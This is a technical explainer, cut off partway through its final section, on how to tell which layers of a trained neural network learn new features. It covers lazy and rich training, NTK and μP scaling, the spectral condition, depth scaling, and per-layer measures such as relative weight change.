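# Methods for identifying which layers of trained neural networks learn new features

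## Layers, features and the three questions asked of a trained layer

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple calculations called layers. The first layer takes in the data, such as the pixels of an image. Each later layer takes in the previous layer's output, and the last one, the output layer, gives the answer, such as one score for "cat" and another for "dog". Training by gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside all the layers together, in small steps that reduce the error on a set of examples. Some layers may still learn nothing. One layer may come to detect fur while its neighbour does much the same as it did when its numbers were random. Researchers have several methods for finding out which layers learned, and the results often conflict, largely because researchers use the methods to answer different questions.

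The numbers that training adjusts are the weights. A typical layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear rule to each entry of the result. The rule called ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, layer ℓ computes

h_ℓ = φ(W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}),

where W_ℓ holds the weights and φ is the nonlinear rule. The entries of h_ℓ are the layer's activations, one for each neuron, and the whole vector is the layer's representation of that input. Weights are the same for every input, while the representation differs from one input to the next. A feature is a property of the input that the activations vary with, often along one direction. If adding stripes to a picture always shifts the activation vector the same way, the layer has a feature for stripes.

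Many deep networks group their layers into residual blocks, which add their output to their input. Leaving out scaling constants, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, write such a layer as h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + W_ℓ φ(h_ℓ). Without residual blocks, adding layers past a certain depth raises the training error, even though the network has more weights. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) explains that residual blocks remedy this by letting each layer learn a deviation from copying its input. This makes it harder to identify which layers learned, since a block that contributes almost nothing still passes on its input.

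### Three questions about one layer

Saying that a layer learned can mean that its weights changed, that its representation changed, or that the network's output depends on the change in representation. One test of the third meaning is to restore the layer's representation from before training, leave the rest of the trained network as it is, and see whether the output changes.

A toy network shows that the three questions can have different answers for the same layer. The network has three layers with one weight each and no nonlinearity, so its output is w₃w₂w₁x. All three weights start at 1, and the task is to output 2x. Suppose training changes only w₁, from 1 to 2. The middle layer's weight stays the same, but its activation for the input 3 rises from 3 to 6 because the layer before it changed. The output relies on that change, since restoring the middle activation to 3 lowers the output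 from 6 to 3. If training instead ends at w₁ = 2, w₂ = ½ and w₃ = 2, the middle weight has halved, but the middle activation is still x.

In wider networks, weights can change without effect even when there is no such coincidence. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives a formula for every set of weights that lets a two-layer linear network solve a task as well as possible. One term in the first layer's weights is arbitrary because it acts only on input directions that never occur in the training data. This term can change by any amount without altering the representation of any training example.

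A representation can also change in a way that doesn't affect the output. Suppose the middle layer of the toy network has a second neuron, and training makes it strongly active but leaves the weight connecting it to the output at zero. The weights and the representation have both changed, but restoring that neuron's old activation doesn't change the output. The formula of Braun and colleagues allows many such changes. In one example, they chose optimal weights for which the hidden representations of a set of items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

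Conversely, an output can rely on a layer that training did not change. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained only the last layer of an image network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It classified 96.8% of the test images correctly, against 99.1% when they trained every layer. The output depended on the earlier layers in both networks, but in the first network those layers had learned nothing. The question is therefore whether the output relies on the change in a layer, not just on the layer itself.

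A yes to that narrower question still doesn't show that the network gained anything from the change. If the weights of one layer in a linear network are doubled and those of the next are halved, the output stays the same for every input. But restoring the old activations between the two layers would then halve the output, because the later layer's weights now match the doubled activations. Braun and colleagues note that the same holds for any invertible transformation of a hidden layer when its inverse is applied to the next layer's weights.

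A layer can also change a lot, by some measures, without the network learning its task. Nam and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a negligible learning rate and strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights towards zero. After 200 passes through the data, its training accuracy was 10.2%, which is chance. But the similarity between the last layer's representations before and after training, scored from 0 to 1, had fallen from 1.0 to 0.20.

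The answer also depends on whether one compares individual neurons or the relations between representations. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), a small network learned to report a position on a ring, and each hidden neuron came to respond to one stretch of it. With further training, individual neurons came to respond to different stretches, but the layer's feature relations, meaning the distances and angles between its representations of different inputs (here positions on the ring), stayed stable.

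### Lazy and rich training

It is possible for a whole network to learn a task while its hidden layers barely change. Write θ for all the weights together, θ₀ for their initial values and f(x; θ) for the output on input x. For small movements of the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it can still be a very complicated function of x. Fitting it amounts to linear regression: the initial sensitivities serve as a fixed stock of features, and training only decides how much of each to use.

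Every network follows this approximation for the first few steps of training. In lazy training, the less expected case, the network still follows it when training stops. In rich training, the network stops following it and its internal features change substantially to fit the task.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that whether a network learns new features depends largely on scale. For example, a model might have a single weight w that starts at 1, an output of α(w² − 1), and a target of 1. With α = 1, the weight has to move from 1 to about 1.41, and the output's sensitivity to it, 2αw, grows by 41%. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach about 1.005, and the sensitivity grows by about half a percent, although the output changes by the same amount. A large multiplier therefore lets the model reach its target with very small weight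 changes, over which the output is nearly linear in the weights.

For squared error, Chizat and colleagues put this into one quantity:

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)².

Training is lazy when κ is far below 1. In the toy model, κ is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.005 for α = 100. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so κ shrinks like 1/α as long as the initial error stays bounded. The argument therefore works best for networks whose output starts at zero. Making layers very wide can also make training lazy, depending on how the initial weights scale with width.

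Their 2019 experiment provided empirical evidence for the distinction. They trained VGG-11, an image network widely used at the time, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They subtracted the network's initial output so that it started at zero, then multiplied the result by a factor α, which ranged from 1 to 10 million in powers of ten. Training ran for 70 passes through the data, with the loss divided by α². Besides accuracy, they measured the "stability of activations", the share of neuron–image pairs at the ReLU layers whose on or off state was the same before and after training. As α grew, accuracy dropped significantly and then levelled off, and the stability of activations suggested that the network had become effectively linear in its weights.

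A second round used wider networks, with α at 10 million for the lazy versions. There the average stability was 100%.

| Method | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard training | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 56.7% |
| Linear method on random features | 84.2% |
| Linear method on hand-designed features | 82.3% |

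The lazy networks did worse than even methods that learn no representation. But they also failed to fit their training data, classifying only 61.0% and 55.0% of the training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues traced this to a badly conditioned linear problem, in which gradient descent progresses quickly along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. They also cite a linearized network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. Some of the gap therefore comes from slow optimization rather than the lack of new features.

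Another limitation is that the published stability figure is an average over all the ReLU layers, so it doesn't identify which layers learned. *Don't be lazy* (2025) applies the idea to single layers, and defines a layer as lazy with respect to a chosen set of the weights before it.

### Why rich does not mean better

Rich training can generalize worse than lazy training, despite the CIFAR-10 result. In a later experiment, Nam and colleagues wrote a code for the correct label into the first ten pixels of each MNIST training image, and a code for a random label into the test images. A network with all its layers trained relied on the code and generalized poorly, while a network with only its last layer trained used the whole image and did better. The experiment was designed to mislead, since the code perfectly predicted the label during training. But rich training moves features towards whatever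 predicts the training labels, and real data also contain such shortcuts.

Training can be rich even when the labels are meaningless. Nam and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 once with the correct labels and once with fully shuffled ones. Test accuracy was 95.0% with the correct labels and 9.5% with the shuffled ones, but their measure of richness, on which 0 is the richest possible, was nearly the same, at 0.031 and 0.034.

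Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found much the same with a measure based on how far the sensitivities ∇f had changed. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the measure did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. It did so on a family of synthetic "staircase" functions, but the difference vanished when they rescaled the network's output, even though the test error was largely unaffected. They suggest scoring usefulness separately, as the test error of the linearized predictor minus that of the trained network.

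The best degree of richness also depends on what the network must learn later. Graldi and colleagues varied a scale parameter from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). When the network learned CIFAR-10 as one fixed task, richer was better throughout. When it learned the same images as a sequence of tasks, the best setting was about 0.1, and above that it forgot earlier tasks at a sharply higher rate. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitted a new linear classifier to the last layer for the 100 classes of a related dataset, CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new classes rose as training became richer, then fell drastically at the richest settings, where accuracy on the original ten classes showed no such drop.

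### What authors mean by "feature"

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the definition of feature learning is much debated. They find agreement only on a minimum requirement, that the hidden activations for a given input must change from their initial values.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four ways that interpretability researchers use the word "feature". It can mean a single neuron, a direction in activation space, a node in a circuit, or an entry in a dictionary that a second network has learned for describing the activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out a more basic ambiguity. "Feature" can refer either to something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, or to what it represents in the input,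 such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation.

Theorists often define features differently, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains. They use ∇f, the sensitivities of the network's output to its weights, and define feature learning as a change in the inner products between those sensitivities for different inputs. This definition is exact, but it does not single out a layer. The output's sensitivity to a weight in layer 2 depends on every layer above it, so a change in these "features" can originate in any layer.

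Some definitions of a feature assume an answer to the third question, whether the feature affects the network's output, which ought to stay open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that should change the network's behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. Under that definition, a structure that doesn't affect the output hardly counts as a feature.

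From here on, "feature" means a property of the input that a layer's activations vary with. The layer encodes this property as the direction along which the activations vary, but whether later parts of the network use it still has to be tested. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the word in nearly the same way, for a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes.

### New compared with what?

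A layer's features can be new in three senses: relative to the same layer before training, to the preceding layer, or to an untrained network.

One can compare a layer before and after training by running the same inputs through the trained network and a saved copy with its initial weights. Any difference in the layer's activations arose during training, but it need not come from a change in the layer's own weights. In the toy network, the middle layer's activation doubled even though its weight did not change.

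Comparing a layer with the one before it shows what is new at that depth, but not whether training produced it, because a layer of random weights also transforms its input. The comparison can also understate what a residual block contributes, since the block's output resembles its input by construction, even where the small addition is the part that matters. Crediting a particular layer with learning requires comparing it with both the previous layer and its own state before training, to see whether it now does something to its input that it did not do before. The middle layer with the fixed weight fails this test because it multiplied its input by 1 at the start and still does.

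The comparison with an untrained network uses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe (a small classifier that predicts a label from a layer's activations). One computes the score for the trained layer and again for the same architecture with random weights. Only the excess over the random-weight score counts as new, because the architecture provides the rest without training. The architecture can provide a lot, since the 96.8% on MNIST came from a network in which only the last layer had learned.

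A layer can change a lot during training and still gain nothing on this comparison, as can happen under weight decay. Two layers can also reach the same score even though one learned much more than the other. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 300 neurons, which process their input step by step, on simple decision tasks. The networks differed in the rank of their initial weight matrix, roughly the number of independent patterns in their connections. After training, they all scored about the same on a measure of how easily the activations for different classes can be separated. The low-rank networks had started with lower scores, so training had improved them more.

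## What scaling theory predicts about which layers learn

How much a layer learns depends partly on the size of the random initial weights, the learning rate of each layer, and any constants that multiply the layers' outputs, all of which are chosen before training. Scaling theory describes how these choices affect each layer as a network becomes wider (more neurons per layer) or deeper (more layers). It predicts trends, such as a change that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the width n grows, rather than exactly how much a particular layer will learn.

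### Why wide networks can keep their initial features

In lazy training a network follows its linear approximation, so what it learns depends only on how the sensitivities ∇f for different inputs relate to one another. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) expresses these relations as a function of two inputs:

K(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) (∂f(x′)/∂θ_p),

where the sum runs over all the weights. If K(x, x′) is large and positive, a training step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler studied fully connected networks under one particular choice of weight sizes and learning rates, the NTK scaling. They proved that as the hidden layers widen, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends on the architecture but not on training.

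For squared error, this gives a formula for the fully trained network, which St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, state as

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Here X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels and f₀ for the untrained network. The network predicts by comparing the input x with every training example, using a similarity measure that training does not change.

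A rough calculation shows why the features barely change. Suppose the last hidden layer has n neurons with activations of typical size 1. Under the NTK scaling, the weight from each neuron to the output is about 1/√n. If each activation shifts by 1/√n in the direction that helps, the shifts add up to an output change of n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1, which is enough to fit a label. Each activation changes by only about 1% in a layer of 10,000 neurons, and by about 0.1% in a layer of a million.

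Maximal update scaling, usually written μP, makes the output weights about 1/n instead. Each neuron then has to change by about 1 to have the same effect on the output, since n × 1/n × 1 = 1. The representation therefore changes by an amount comparable to its size, however wide the layer is.

The same difference also affects the earlier hidden layers, because their gradients pass back through the output weights. Under the NTK scaling these gradients are √n times larger than under μP, but the hidden layers' learning rates are n times smaller, so their updates are √n times smaller, or 64 times smaller at a width of 4096. Dividing the network's output by √n and adjusting the learning rate turns the NTK scaling into μP, so this is another case where an output multiplier determines whether training is lazy.

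Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, tested these predictions on ReLU networks with two hidden layers and widths from 16 to 4096. The networks were trained to tell airplanes from cars in 200 CIFAR-10 images, and all reached almost zero training error. As the width n grew, the relative change in the second hidden layer's representation stayed roughly constant under μP and, as predicted, fell like 1/√n under the NTK scaling. The task was tiny, but at each width the two networks differed only in their scaling.

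St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute the conclusion that NTK networks learn no features. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of text8, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, and measured how far the last hidden layer's activation vector moved.

| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the whole vector | 4.90 | 10.56 |
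| Largest change in a single neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |

They also prove that, with probability 1, training changes the inner product between the layer's representations of two inputs, even in the limit of infinite width. They conclude that, in the lazy regime, researchers should look for features in such relations between inputs rather than in single neurons.

Neither result shows that the features change substantially. Under the NTK scaling, the length of the activation vector grows like √n, so a shift of constant length becomes a shrinking fraction of it. Similarly, the proof allows the change in an inner product to be nonzero but negligible relative to its total size. The experiment is also a poor example of the infinite-width regime, because the typical change per neuron (each distance divided by √n) rises from 0.049 at the smaller width to 0.061 at the larger one, whereas the theory predicts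 a fall.

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue more convincingly against an earlier negative result. In 2021 Yang and Hu found that the word representations of an infinitely wide NTK network were random and useless for completing analogies. Their proof covered a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, in which the representations of any two words start out uncorrelated. With two hidden ReLU layers, the representations of different words are correlated from the start. But the formula St-Arnaud and colleagues use gives every pair of different words the same initial correlation, 1/π or about 0.32. That correlation comes from the architecture and carries no information about which words are alike.

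### The spectral condition

The counting argument gives a rule for how large each layer's updates must be. Yang, Simon and Bernstein state the rule in terms of the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. For a layer that takes n_{ℓ−1} activations and produces n_ℓ, their spectral condition is

‖W_ℓ‖ ~ √(n_ℓ / n_{ℓ−1}) and ‖ΔW_ℓ‖ ~ √(n_ℓ / n_{ℓ−1}),

where ΔW_ℓ is the change in the weights from one training step, and "~" means that the two sides stay within a constant factor of each other as the layers widen. Between layers of equal width, both norms simply have to stay roughly constant. The condition on W_ℓ keeps the activations at an ordinary size, and the condition on ΔW_ℓ makes them change by a comparable amount. If the updates are larger than this, training blows up as the width grows.

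The more familiar Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, can badly understate what an update does. A 4096 by 4096 matrix W with independent random entries of mean 0 and variance 1/4096 has a Frobenius norm of about √(4096² × 1/4096) = 64 and a spectral norm of about 2. Multiplying a typical input by W roughly preserves its length.

A rank-one update ΔW = uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1, takes the part of the input that lies along v and sends it in the direction u. Its Frobenius norm and spectral norm are both 1, so adding it to W changes W by 1/64, or about 1.6%, in Frobenius norm. But if the input h points along v, then ΔWh is as long as h, and so about as long as Wh, which means the output changes by about 100%.

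By contrast, a dense random update whose entries have variance 1/4096² also has a Frobenius norm of 1, but it changes the output for any input by about √(4096 × 1/4096²) = 1/64, again about 1.6%.

| Update to W | Change in Frobenius norm | Change in spectral norm | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one, input aligned with it | 1.6% | 50% | 100% |
| Rank-one, random input | 1.6% | 50% | 1.6% |
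| Dense random | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

*Each change in norm is the norm of the update divided by the norm of W.*

Gradient descent produces updates aligned with the layer's input. For a single training example, the gradient for a layer's weights is the backpropagated error signal g multiplied by the layer's input h, so ΔW = −η g hᵀ, where η is the learning rate. This update has rank one and is exactly aligned with h. The update for a batch is the average of these single-example updates. Yang and colleagues found that its effective rank stayed below 10 in a layer of 300 neurons, even for large batches.

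This explains why people often say that the weights of wide networks barely move. In the airplane and car experiment, the relative change in Frobenius norm could fall with width under μP even though the representation kept changing by the same fraction. A small change in Frobenius norm is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing.

As the three-weight toy network showed, a layer's representation can also change while its own weights stay fixed. Yang and colleagues point out that if the first layer's updates satisfy the spectral condition and every later layer's weights stay fixed, the representations still change by the right amount at every depth. Leaving out a small cross term, the change at layer ℓ+1 has two parts:

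Δh_{ℓ+1} ≈ ΔW_ℓ φ(h_ℓ) + W_ℓ Δφ(h_ℓ).

The ΔW_ℓ term is the layer's own contribution, while the Δφ(h_ℓ) term passes on changes from earlier layers. μP requires the layer's own contribution to keep its size as the network widens, which rules out networks in which only the first few layers learn.

*GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in language models that use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several attention heads share some of their weights. For these models, the existing version of μP passed the usual test, which measures how much the activations change in each step. Yet the best learning rate shifted with the amount of sharing. The models failed when the test measured the spectral norm of the weight updates instead, because that norm also varied with the amount of sharing. The activation test had missed the fault because it also picked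 up changes passed on from earlier layers.

Chickering and colleagues therefore propose defining feature learning by the spectral condition instead of a condition on activations. This definition is better for finding the layers that learned, because it doesn't count changes that a layer merely passed on. They also had to modify the norm for low-rank matrices. A random input almost never points in the direction that such a matrix stretches most, as in the middle row of the table, so they use the average stretch over random inputs.

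Richer training isn't always better for a single fixed task, although Graldi and colleagues found that it was better throughout. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) trained several image networks on CIFAR-100 with different output multipliers, where smaller values give richer training. They trained each network until it classified over 99% of its training images correctly. Every architecture had its best test accuracy at an intermediate multiplier. In one architecture, the best accuracy was 59.76%, compared with 53.57% at the usual multiplier of 1, and accuracy fell again at still smaller multipliers.

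Their analysis of a two-layer network suggests that very rich training can worsen generalization because the neurons line up with a few directions in the training data before the error falls much, and these directions may be partly accidental. With too little feature learning, the network instead overfits in the ordinary way. μP therefore lets a researcher keep the amount of feature change steady across widths, but does not determine how much is best.

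### What changes as networks get deeper

Depth brings a further problem in residual networks, because each extra block adds something more to the running total. Scaling theory compensates by multiplying every block's output by a factor that shrinks with the number of blocks L:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h_ℓ).

Before training, the blocks' outputs point in random directions and partly cancel, so their sum has size about √L × L^(−α). This stays bounded as L grows only if α is at least 0.5. During training, all the blocks change to reduce the same loss, so their changes tend to add up. For the total change to stay the same size as L grows, each block should contribute about 1/L of it. A block's weights must then move by about L^(α−1), since L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L.

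These requirements allow any α between 0.5 and 1. *Don't be lazy* argues for α = 1 by considering how a block responds to its own weights. Suppose each block has just two weights, so that F(h) = w₂w₁h. If training moves them by Δw₁ and Δw₂, the block's output changes by

L^(−α) (w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂) h + L^(−α) Δw₁Δw₂ h.

The linear approximation omits only the product Δw₁Δw₂. If each weight change is about L^(α−1), the linear part is about L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = L^(−1), and the nonlinear part is about L^(−α) × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is therefore about L^(α−1).

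With α = 0.5 and 100 layers, the weights move by about 0.1, the linear part is about 0.01 and the nonlinear part is about 0.001. The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is therefore one tenth, and in a network of 10,000 layers it would be one hundredth. With α = 1, the ratio doesn't shrink as layers are added. Blocks with more layers inside them follow the same pattern, because a term with k weight changes has size L^(−α) × L^(k(α−1)). *Don't be lazy* calls the α = 1 scaling CompleteP, short for complete feature learning, because only this value keeps every layer from becoming lazy with respect to any of the weights before it.

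At α = 0.5, the changes from all the blocks still add up to a substantial change in the representation. The network is "lazy" in the sense that each block's nonlinear response to changes in its own weights disappears. Comparing activations before and after training could not detect this kind of laziness, because the activations would still change substantially.

The main experimental tests are indirect. If training works the same way in networks of every depth, the best learning rate for a shallow network should also be best for a deep one. *Don't be lazy* tested this on language models of 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The best learning rate stayed the same across depths only for α = 1. It changed with depth for α = 0.5 and for μP, which adjusts for width but leaves the blocks' outputs unscaled.

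CompleteP also saved computation. The table compares models with about 1.9 billion parameters on the same text. "Compute saved" is relative to what μP would need to reach the same loss. Lower loss is better.

| Scaling | Loss, 32 layers | Compute saved | Loss, 179 layers | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP | 2.302 | – | 2.386 | – |
| α = 0.5 | 2.326 | −19.6% | 2.417 | −23.7% |
| CompleteP (α = 1) | 2.286 | 11.8% | 2.330 | 34.4% |

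The 32-layer models had the most efficient shape for their size, and the 179-layer models were the deepest in the comparison. The larger saving in the deeper models fits the theory, but it doesn't measure what any layer learned. *Don't be lazy* attributes the gap to μP's learning rate, which becomes more unsuitable as depth increases. An unsuitable learning rate could hurt a model whether or not its layers were lazy.

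According to *Don't be lazy*, Yang, Yu and colleagues argued in 2023 that no value of α allows the learning rate to carry over perfectly and that α = 0.5 works best in practice. They based this on a heuristic about the diversity of features in different layers. Before training, the blocks together make an order-1 change to the input at α = 0.5, but a change of only about 1/√L at α = 1, or a tenth as much at 100 layers. An untrained network at α = 1 therefore nearly copies its input from block to block, so neighbouring layers start out almost identical and have to become different through training. *Don't be lazy* answers mainly with its experiments, where α = 1 did better both at carrying over the learning rate and at performance in practice.

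Chickering and colleagues derive α = 1 differently, and say that no separate rule against laziness is needed. They treat each block as a unit x + βg(x) and bound how much L such blocks can lengthen a vector. The bound grows with Lβ, so it stays constant only if β is about 1/L. It assumes the worst case, in which the blocks' contributions add up without cancelling. At initialization they partly cancel, which permits α = 0.5. The derivation also assumes that training changes each block's function g by an amount that doesn't shrink with depth. This already excludes lazy blocks, because at α = 0.5 the weights inside a block move by only L^(−0.5). The argument is simpler than the one in *Don't be lazy*, but it still seems to rely on a rule against laziness, as one of its assumptions.

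*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) separates whether layers are lazy from whether the best learning rate carries over to deeper networks. It studies Scion, an optimizer that directly controls the spectral norm of each hidden layer's update. On a small GPT model, the best learning rate carried over from shallow to deep networks at both α = 0.5 and α = 1. Where the best values did not match exactly, the losses differed by less than 0.04%. On an image network, the match at α = 0.5 was looser, and the competing learning rates gave losses that differed by up to 6.3% in the deepest version.

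The blocks nevertheless became lazy at α = 0.5. In a residual network on MNIST, averaged over 50 random starts, the difference between the true change and its linear approximation shrank like 1/√L, as the two-weight example predicts, but it did not shrink at α = 1. The GPT model's loss also fell steadily with depth only at α = 1, though that comparison used a single random start. The learning rate carried over at both values of α, so a learning rate that carries over is poor evidence that a network's layers are not lazy.

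With optimizers like Scion, a weight change of a given size also has a different effect on the output. Scion replaces the gradient matrix with one that has equal singular values, so the new matrix stretches all the directions it acts on equally. If the gradient has full rank, a step of spectral norm 1 on the 4096 by 4096 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 64, as large as that of W, and changes the output for every input by about 100%. This case matters in practice because recent Kimi and DeepSeek models were trained with Muon, a related optimizer. Even with ordinary optimizers, the aligned case is an idealization. Pot and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Kosson and colleagues that μP's alignment assumptions hold only briefly at the start of large training runs.

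### How fast a layer's representation moves

Rules based on width and depth describe limits. Chizat and Netrapalli (2023), in *The Feature Speed Formula*, give an equation that holds for any architecture at any moment of training, provided the gradient steps are very small:

speed of h_v = (Σ_{ℓ≤v} η_ℓ ‖∇_ℓ𝓛‖²) / (‖b_v‖ cos θ_v).

Here 𝓛 is the training loss, η_ℓ is the learning rate of layer ℓ, and ∇_ℓ𝓛 is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. The numerator is the rate at which the updates to layer v and all earlier layers reduce the loss. The vector b_v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at layer v, and θ_v is the angle between the direction in which that representation moves and the direction that would reduce the loss fastest.

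If cos θ_v is small, the representation has to move far to reduce the loss a little, because most of its movement is in directions that don't help. Chizat and Netrapalli show that in plain ReLU networks with random weights, cos θ_v falls like 1/√ℓ with depth. At layer 100 it is about a tenth of its value near the input, so, other things being equal, that layer moves about ten times as fast for the same reduction in loss. In linear residual networks whose blocks are scaled by 1/√L or less, cos θ_v doesn't fall this way.

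A fast-moving representation is therefore not necessarily learning more. The sum in the numerator also includes every layer up to v, so the speed at layer v partly reflects updates to earlier layers. Each term in the sum gives one layer's own contribution to reducing the loss, but a term can be large because the layer rescales its output rather than forming a new feature.

### How layers share the work of separating classes

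The results on width and depth say little about why, in one network of fixed size, the early layers might learn more than the late ones or the other way round. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, take up this question for classification. They measure how well layer ℓ separates the classes by

D_ℓ = log (variance within classes / variance between classes).

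The variance within classes is the spread of the representations of, say, all handwritten 3s around their average, summed over all neurons. The variance between classes is the spread of the class averages. D_ℓ is therefore low when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. Layer ℓ's contribution is d_ℓ = D_{ℓ−1} − D_ℓ, the amount by which it reduces D from the previous layer.

For example, suppose the ratio of the variances is 128 at the input and 1 after seven layers. If every layer reduces the ratio by the same factor, each halves it and has a share of log 2, about 0.69. If the first six layers keep their random weights and leave the ratio unchanged, the last layer's share is log 128, about 4.85, and the others' shares are zero.

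He and Su found that in many well-trained networks, each layer reduces the ratio by nearly the same factor. Researchers have proved this law of data separation for linear networks with a particular kind of initial weights, trained with an idealized, noise-free form of gradient descent. Many other networks do not follow the law, and Shi and colleagues set out to explain when it holds.

They trained networks on MNIST while varying two things. One was the nonlinearity. They used LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant instead of replacing them with zero, and chose six constants from 1, which makes the network linear, to 0, which gives ordinary ReLU. The other was the amount of randomness in training. They changed this in four separate ways:

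- adding noise to the images and labels
- raising the learning rate
- increasing dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training
- using smaller batches, which make each gradient less accurate

They averaged the results over ten runs and plotted them in phase diagrams, which show the pattern of shares for each combination of nonlinearity and noise. All four diagrams look alike. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the deep layers do most of the separating, and the network resembles one whose early layers kept their random weights. Adding noise evens out the shares. With weak nonlinearity and a lot of noise, the early layers do more of the separating than the late ones. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and in convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image.

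The theory explains this with a chain of blocks joined by springs. One end of the chain is fixed, and the other is at a distance y. All the blocks start at the fixed end, so the last spring is stretched to the full length y and pulls them towards the other end. The stretch of each spring stands for one layer's share. The pull on the last block stands for the training error, and it weakens as the block moves towards the other end. Friction between the blocks and the floor stands for nonlinearity, which weakens the training signal on its way to the early layers.

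Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. With friction, a block stops moving once the difference between the pulls on its two sides is no larger than the friction. Springs nearer the pulled end therefore stay longer, by

d_{ℓ+1} − d_ℓ = μ/k,

where μ is the friction against movement towards the pulled end and k is the stiffness of the springs. With three springs, a total stretch of 3, a stiffness of 1 and friction of 0.2, the stretches are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The spring that stands for the deepest layer stretches most.

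Noise shakes the blocks and helps them slide past the friction. To explain why strong noise reverses the shares instead of only evening them out, Shi and colleagues assume that the friction against movement away from the pulled end, μ′, is greater than the friction against movement toward it, μ. Under very strong noise, the difference between neighbouring springs becomes (μ − μ′)/2k. If μ′ is 0.4 in the example, the difference is −0.1 and the stretches become 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. They justify the assumption by arguing that noise such as dropout accumulates as activations pass through the network, so the deepest layers receive the noisiest gradients.

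The simple model matches real networks impressively well, both during training and in the final shares. But the friction is an analogy, and Shi and colleagues don't derive its value from a network's weights or data. The model can explain which way the balance will shift when someone adds dropout or changes the nonlinearity, but it doesn't predict the shares for a new network in advance. It also currently applies only to networks whose hidden layers are alike, which excludes many practical designs.

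Test accuracy on MNIST was highest where the shares were about equal. Shi and colleagues connect this to the chain, which stores the least energy when all its springs stretch equally. They also tested the idea on a convolutional network whose deep layers had the largest shares. As they had predicted, adding noise through more dropout evened out the shares and improved test accuracy. The shares could therefore be a useful guide for choosing training settings. The result is weaker evidence that equal shares cause better generalization, since dropout is a standard way to reduce overfitting and might have raised accuracy regardless of the shares.

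The shares help identify the layers that learned because they compare each layer with the one before it. But they leave out any feature that doesn't separate the classes at that layer. For example, an early layer might learn to detect strokes that a later layer combines into digits, and the later layer would get the larger share. Variances also ignore the shape of each class's cloud of points, which a measure called manifold capacity takes into account. A small share needs checking against an untrained baseline, since a layer with random weights can shift the ratio somewhat.

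## Measuring how far each layer's weights moved

The simplest measurement on a real network needs only two saved copies of its weights, one from before training and one from after. For each layer, one subtracts the first copy from the second and divides the size of the difference by the size of the starting weights. With the Frobenius norm, this gives the relative weight change:

ρ_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ(after) − W_ℓ(before)‖_F / ‖W_ℓ(before)‖_F.

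A value of 0.01 means that the difference is 1% as large as the starting weights. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) applies this formula to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network. In that case, "before" refers to the pretrained weights, so the score leaves out everything the layer learned during pretraining.

### What each choice of measure hides

As the rank-one update showed, the Frobenius norm can make a concentrated change look small. The spectral norm detects such a change but ignores how many directions changed. An update that stretches one direction by 1 has the same spectral norm as one that stretches 4,096 directions by 1.

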